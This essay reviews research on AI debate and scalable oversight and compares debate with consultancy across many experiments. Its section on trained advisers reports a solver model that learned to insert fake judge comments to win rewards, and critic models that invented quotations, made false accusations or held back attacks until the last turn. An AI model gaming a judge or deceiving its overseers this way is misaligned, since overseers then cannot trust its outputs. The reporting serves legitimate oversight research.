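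The exact result in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) is that either the test identifies the informed forecaster or the other forecaster's predictions were close to hers. For example, suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins at random, which land heads 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the time, and tosses it repeatedly. A forecaster who didn't see the draw says 50 per cent for the first toss, which is the correct probability for the draw and toss together. A rival who saw the draw says 90 per cent, and the gap between their forecasts reflects what he doesn't know. But after two heads he can work out that the next toss has an 89 per cent chance of heads, and from then on it hardly matters which of them the novice follows.

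If neither forecaster is informed, the comparison shows only who is less wrong. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, the chance of rain is always 50 per cent, but one forecaster says 60 per cent every day and the other says 10. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. The ratio of the probabilities they gave to this weather is

(0.6⁵ × 0.4⁵) / (0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵) ≈ 135

so the novice will strongly prefer the forecaster who says 60 per cent, although she is wrong too.

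Kavaler and Smorodinsky also want a test to be *error-free*, which roughly means that if one forecaster has the correct model, the test will probably not rank the other higher. They note that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test lacks this property and construct one that has it. But no test can guarantee that a correct forecaster will rank above every possible rival.

Debate similarly needs one of the two experts to defend the truth. With forecasters, though, the evidence is the weather rather than an argument, and it takes many days to collect enough of it. The mayor therefore can't use this method to find the chance that his bridge will collapse this winter.

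### When the judge's own view becomes the standard

The mayor required every bar to carry twice its heaviest load, but he could have set the standard at three times. An engineer can estimate how many collapses the stricter standard would prevent and what it would cost, but she can't work out from those figures how much a town should spend to prevent one death. Goldman defines experts by their true beliefs, so if there is no true answer to that question, no one is an expert on it in his sense.

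Formal analyses of debate with an oracle avoid this problem because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they treat human judgements as defining what is correct. The right answer about the standard is then whatever follows from the mayor's judgements. Perfect play leads to the conclusion he would reach if he could consider every argument and reply. That conclusion is definite, and the theorems apply again, as long as he would always answer the same small question in the same way.

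This standard has several attractions. The mayor may think twice the load is enough until Ford tells him that school buses use the bridge, and his view after hearing this is a better guide to what he cares about than his first reaction. For some questions, there seems to be no other standard. If a traveller would choose Bali after hearing everything about the passport, the prices and the heat, she doesn't seem to have missed any fact about which holiday suits her. People can also hold a debate without first settling whether moral truths exist.

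But someone can consider everything available and still be wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. A judge who heard every argument in 1880 would probably have concluded that it existed. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. If there are moral truths, a judge could be just as wrong about them, and nobody could discover the mistake by experiment.

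The definition also counts two judges as right when they contradict each other. This is harmless if they are choosing their own holidays, but much harder to accept if they are deciding how much risk other people should bear. And if a judge's conclusion depends on the order in which he hears the arguments, there is no single conclusion he would reach after hearing them all.

### Cognitive islands

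Even if value judgements can be true, a novice may have no way to tell who is good at making them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a *cognitive island* if people need expertise in it to recognise its experts. A field is a cognitive island only if outsiders have no test of expertise in it and it isn't linked to another field where they do have one.

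Axe-throwing fails the first condition, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Particle physics may meet it, since most people can't tell a good theory from a bad one. But nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands. An immoral person wouldn't recognise good moral advice, and no other field seems to depend on the judgements of jazz critics.

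The ethicist Michael Cholbi concluded that people who need advice from moral experts cannot identify them. Nguyen is less pessimistic. He thinks someone with fairly good moral judgement can find an adviser with better judgement, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose one who makes him worse. Nguyen calls the result a *runaway echo chamber*, in which a person's errors lead him to trust bad experts, who then reinforce the errors. This can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

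A debate that ends in a moral judgement doesn't get a judge off such an island, because he applies the same flawed sensibility to that last step as he would have to the whole question. Splitting the question helps only if he judges small moral questions better than large ones. This is plausible for someone who is merely confused, but less so for the Klansman, whose prejudice affects his answers to small questions too.

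### AI debaters on moral questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested debate on questions without an agreed answer. They started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four language models for their view on each one five times. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

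The models won more often when they argued for the view they had given beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But language models learn from similar material, so the judge may instead have started with the same views as the debaters and favoured the side that matched them.

The judge's consistency fits this explanation. In debates where both models wrote their arguments at the same time, each model argued both sides of a question, yet the judge chose the same side in about 85 per cent of its verdicts on average. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, but they did not measure those beliefs, and some positions may be easier to defend.

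Two other results are relevant to using human judgement as a standard. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one of the pairings, so the order of the arguments affected its conclusion. When another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without knowing which debater held which view, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

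The experiment can't show whether debate led to correct answers, because there was no answer key. It also had no human judges, and Carro and colleagues call their method of measuring the models' beliefs relatively weak.

### Weighing evidence that overlaps

Suppose two art historians debate whether a pupil of Rembrandt painted a portrait. If the workshop left no records, they can't know, and the debate may show only which of them argues better. The judge can instead ask which answer the present evidence supports, and the correct answer may then be "neither". But somebody has to weigh the brushwork, the pigments and the letters together to decide what the evidence supports.

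Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing protocol works well for claims that rest on a body of evidence. Debate usually breaks a claim into the steps of a deduction, and the judge can easily combine the results because the conclusion is right if every step is right. But each part of a body of evidence yields only a probability, and the errors in different parts may be correlated.

One example is a set of ten research papers, each giving some evidence that a new AI system isn't *scheming*, or secretly pursuing its own goals. If the papers all rely on the same false theory of how such systems behave, their arguments may all fail.

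Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts out undecided, and each paper is twice as likely to report good news if the system is safe as if it isn't. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers report good news just as often about a dangerous system as about a safe one:

| Papers, all reporting good news | Confidence if the papers are independent | Confidence if they share the doubtful theory |
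|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 91% |

The doubt about the theory hardly matters for one paper, but it limits how confident a reader can be, however many papers are added. Someone who ignores it after ten papers puts the risk at one in a thousand when it is about one in eleven. Every paper may still be correct as far as it goes, in which case a critic looking for a false step won't find one.

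Goldman's novice faced a similar problem with surveyors who copied each other, but he had only a few people to ask about. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers can depend on each other in groups even when no two are correlated. The reviewers may also share a bias. Breaking up the question still leaves some parts that need judgement, such as how relevant a particular experiment is, and human experts may disagree about them.

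Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this problem, because Bob has to say how the subclaims are correlated as well as how probable each one is. That helps with correlations he knows about. If nobody has noticed that ten papers share an assumption, neither debater will mention it, and the judge will be as overconfident as before. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring the problem directly by testing how well AI systems predict sets of correlated events.

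### What a debate can still settle

Suppose Evans and Ford debate whether the town should raise its standard from twice the load to three times. Evans says the work would cost £6 million, and Ford says £2 million. The mayor asks for builders' quotes, which come to about £2 million, so Evans gives up that point. They agree that the stricter standard would probably save one life in fifty years. Ford thinks saving that life is worth £2 million, and Evans doesn't.

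The mayor still has to decide, but he now knows that the decision depends on how much the town should pay to save a life, which isn't an engineering question. Before the debate, he might have deferred to whichever engineer had better credentials. Those credentials are no reason to prefer either engineer's view on this question, and he can put it to the voters.

Debate can expose errors of fact in the other cases too. If one historian relies on a letter from the pupil, her rival can show that the paper it was written on dates from after his death. That removes one reason for thinking that the pupil painted the portrait, but it doesn't show that he didn't. Bowkis and colleagues note that debate may also reveal a flawed argument in research by examining a single step that the rest depends on. When a claim is vague, debate can show that the dispute is about a word, as when two debaters accept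 every measurement of a man and still disagree about whether he is tall.

The judge may have to change the rewards to get this benefit. If the mayor always names a winner, Evans has a reason to keep disputing the builders' quotes, because admitting that he and Ford disagree only about values would let the mayor's own preferences decide the result. The mayor could instead pay each engineer for the factual errors they expose and name no winner on the remaining disagreement about values.

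## Experiments with non-expert judges

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers rather than questions of value, because researchers need to check whether the judge was right. The judge doesn't know the answers, either because she lacks the skill to work them out or because the researchers have hidden a document from her. The researchers assign opposite answers to two advisers, usually language models, so one adviser has to defend a false answer. The judge reads their exchange and picks an answer.

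Researchers usually test whether the rivalry helps by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues to the judge. They give this adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser will be right only half the time. That makes consultancy easy to beat. The same judge would do much better with the advisers people normally consult, who are right more often than not. Some researchers therefore use *open consultancy*, in which the adviser defends whichever answer it prefers.

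The judge in the debate theorem checks only one final step, but the judge in these experiments rules on the whole question. If she gets it wrong, the honest adviser may have missed the winning reply, or the judge may have failed to recognise it. She may also get it right merely because she liked one side's tone, rather than because she followed the argument.

### Hidden texts, from 2018 to 2024

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, used the classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six dots. When two debaters took turns choosing the dots, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59 to 89 per cent. In an early experiment with people, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that short debates about a long story did not help readers answer questions about it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, introduced consultancy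 and had better results with debate. Its skilled human debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see, and judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in consultancy.

Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent without help, and AI judges answered 76 per cent correctly, compared with 48 per cent. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues added tasks such as mathematics and programming, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

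Hiding a text from a judge deprives her of information, which is a different problem from lacking the expertise to understand it. If the question is why a character left home, and the story says that she owed money, the honest adviser can quote that sentence and the judge will understand it. A patient who reads her own blood test has all the information and still doesn't know what it means. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence. The hidden-text experiments are good evidence that debate works when the dispute ends in something the judge can read for herself, but they can't show how often experts could bring a dispute to that point.

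### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues tested people on a hundred pairs of statements about little-known science and technology, without hiding any document. They chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Someone who believes this will probably also give the wrong answer to a question about American policy on supersonic flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated that question in three turns of up to 100 words each.

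Debate raised the number of judges who were right from 38 of 92 (41.3 per cent) to 53 (57.6 per cent). Among the 80 judges in the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be chance.

The improvement is evidence for debate, but the final score is weaker evidence, because people guessing at random would get 53 or more out of 92 right about 9 per cent of the time. The debate group also happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Another group, whose members each read a debate before discussing it with others, rose from 52 to 63 per cent. When Carro and colleagues pooled the two groups, 61 per cent of the verdicts were right, which is unlikely to be luck with this many judges. Of the judges who were at least 75 per cent confident, 74 per cent were right.

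This experiment tests whether a judge's existing errors decide the result. It tests a mild version of the problem, because the debaters didn't know what their judge believed, so a dishonest debater couldn't target those errors. The statements also required specialised knowledge but little reasoning, so there was no long argument to hide a flaw in. The judges had no documents to consult, so they couldn't check a disputed fact even when the debaters had narrowed the dispute to a single fact.

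In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited as judges 34 people who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. One claim the judges assessed was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. The judges could question their advisers, which were copies of GPT-4o and could cite scientific sources.

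Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while in consultancy it went from 61.4 to 60.0. Both groups of judges improved by about seven points with debate. The sceptics also improved by five points with consultancy, so the advantage of debate was clear only for the mainstream judges, who became less accurate after hearing a consultant. The consultancy results show how much one adviser could do in either direction:

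| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The truth | 135 | 90% |
| Right | The falsehood | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | The truth | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | The falsehood | 90 | 19% |

A consultant defending a falsehood persuaded about half of the judges who had started with the right answer to abandon it. Overall, judges ended up siding with the consultant 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. Debate mainly protected people who were already right. Among judges who began with the right answer but little confidence, 12 per cent abandoned it after a debate, compared with 41 per cent after a consultancy. Debate was less good at correcting people who were sure of a wrong answer. Only a third of them changed their minds, and consultancy did at least as well.

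Neither experiment shows why the honest side did better. Irving and colleagues' explanation would be that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But developers also train language models to be truthful, so the adviser with the false answer may have argued less well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look beyond the verdicts and check whether the honest adviser exposed a particular false statement and whether the judge changed her mind because of it.

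### Advisers who are usually right

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

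Recchia and colleagues chose questions that ordinary people would find hard, about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model's answers were right 75 per cent of the time, and the 192 participants knew it was usually right. After talking to it, they were right 71 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting its answer every time.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is similar to a one-round debate. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the questions the model got wrong, those who read both sides were clearly more accurate. An opposing argument is most useful when the adviser is mistaken, and a good adviser isn't mistaken often enough for this to change overall accuracy much.

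In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes searching the internet. After their research they were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Half of them also had a list of points to check, written by the model, but it didn't help. Paying $15 for each right answer didn't remove the bias either. Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers. They were right 73 per cent of the time, about as often as the 106 who saw the answers, and two of them scored higher than anyone in that group.

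Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, and here a record of 75 per cent was better evidence than anything the participants learned from the arguments. The experiments also bear on the assumption that a judge is right about small steps. The freelancers could check individual facts, but each fact that supported the model seems to have raised their confidence in its whole answer. An opposing debater would have told them which fact mattered, but Recchia and colleagues did not include one. In the published version, they say their results reveal little about how promising more elaborate methods are.

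### Weaker AI systems as judges

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, which is a harder baseline to beat than most. In open consultancy, a language model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution to a weaker model. In debate, a critic also examined the solution and gave a verdict on whether it was correct. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong.

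They measured the judge with a score that averages how well it recognises right and wrong solutions, so that a judge who approves everything does badly. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the solution itself:

| Adviser and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
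| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairs at the bottom, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking once it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds mathematics problems and restates the condition as a minimum level of ability for the judge.

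In the three successful pairs, the judges gave the same verdict with or without further rounds of argument 94 to 99 per cent of the time. In the theorem's game, by contrast, each round halves the dispute, and only the last makes it small enough for the judge to settle. The critic in the experiment behaved more like Clark, the surveyor who reads a colleague's report and looks for mistakes. The experiment therefore supports asking for a second opinion, but it doesn't test whether a long exchange lets a judge settle questions far beyond her own ability.

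Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 and that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72 to 48. The stronger models probably knew most of the answers already, so they had little to gain. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate strengthened that belief. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time, more often than the human judges. An AI judge's response to a debate seems to depend heavily on the model and its instructions, so these results don't reliably show how human novices would respond.

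*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has two advisers work together instead of competing. They start with different answers to an expert-level question, at least one of which is right. They look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and each may adopt the other's answer. If they still disagree, a weaker model decides between them. Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent in ordinary debates, which is about the rate expected from picking one of the two answers at random.

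The method depends on advisers who want to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume this, and acknowledge that a dishonest adviser would be a problem. Their judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the advisers agree, so two colluding experts could convince it of almost anything. A novice who trusts both experts' motives should probably ask them to resolve their differences, while one who doesn't will want them to compete. But the poor result for debate suggests that, even when both debaters are capable, the judge may be unable to tell which has won.

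### Panels

Panels helped human judges. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate. The majority was right 43 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the final figure to 65 per cent. Discussion among the judges did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63 per cent beforehand and 62 per cent afterwards.

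Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no reliable difference, but changing its composition did. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned right answers in 16.5 per cent of cases and wrong answers in 8.6 per cent. In panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, they abandoned right answers in 11 per cent of cases and wrong answers in 28 per cent. This fits the argument that a jury is useful only if its members make different mistakes. The researchers varied the models and backgrounds together, so the results don't show which of the two helped.

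### Advisers trained to win

The theorem assumes perfect players, but the advisers in all these experiments argued as well as they could without special training. Training them to win tests whether better play helps judges reach the truth. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. Training a lone consultant to be convincing brought no such improvement.

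Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model, Alice, to solve mathematics problems, and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted the solution. Alice soon learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments, and its accuracy was falling even as its rewards rose. In the debate version, a critic called Bob earned a reward when the judge rejected Alice's solution. Alice did not learn to impersonate the judge in this version, and its accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent. The peak without Bob was 72.6 per cent, and a model trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent.

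Without a length limit, though, Bob won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards his very long arguments. A limit of 150 words or less solved this but kept Bob from explaining subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob began inventing quotations and accusing Alice of mistakes it hadn't made. Letting Alice reply in these debates made the verdicts more reliable. So a reply can matter once critics have learned to bluff, although it made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment with untrained critics.

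In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, whichever it was. Bob learned which solutions were right, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. This is a problem for the idea that the expert with the true answer needs only to play well. The task also differed from the theorem because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not the reasoning behind it. Even if Bob exposed a false step, the answer could still be right by luck, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem to find out.

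*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (Wells et al., 2026) describes a similar experiment in which a critic learned to cheat. It condemned every solution in strong language. In longer debates, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept getting better. Apparently, the solver's best strategy was still to be right, even though it usually lost. This result is encouraging for someone who wants to train a better adviser, but not for a mayor who has to act on the judge's verdict. The results come from a single set of runs, so other runs might turn out differently.

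### Persuasion without an opponent

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured persuasion in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Human and AI persuaders each tried to win a listener over to a position on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debaters moved listeners 8.3 points, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a professional canvasser increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI increased it by about 21 pence.

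The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners' suspicion that a partner was lying had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

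These listeners were in the position of a judge in a consultancy, since nobody contradicted the persuader. Most policy questions have no answer key, so the experiment can't show that the AI systems led people to wrong conclusions. But it does show that a novice can't count on noticing falsehoods by herself, and that she may mistake a large number of points for a strong case. This is a problem for Goldman's advice to notice whose points go unanswered. If one expert makes 37 claims and the other has time to answer 12, the remaining 25 go unanswered whether or not they are true. A debate that must follow a single disputed claim removes the advantage of making more claims.

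### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly scored whether a judge's verdict was right and have paid far less attention to whether she found the real error. If a judge rejects a faulty computer program because the critic described a bug it doesn't have, an ordinary experiment counts this as a success. But a judge who rejects bad answers for bad reasons may do well on easy questions and fail on harder ones.

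They therefore collected questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with long solutions in which experts had identified many of the errors. Some programming examples include an argument that is right about whether the program works but wrong about its faults. Debates about such material could test the theorem's assumptions separately. If experts have marked the false step, researchers can check whether the critic leads the judge to it, and then whether she recognises it as false.
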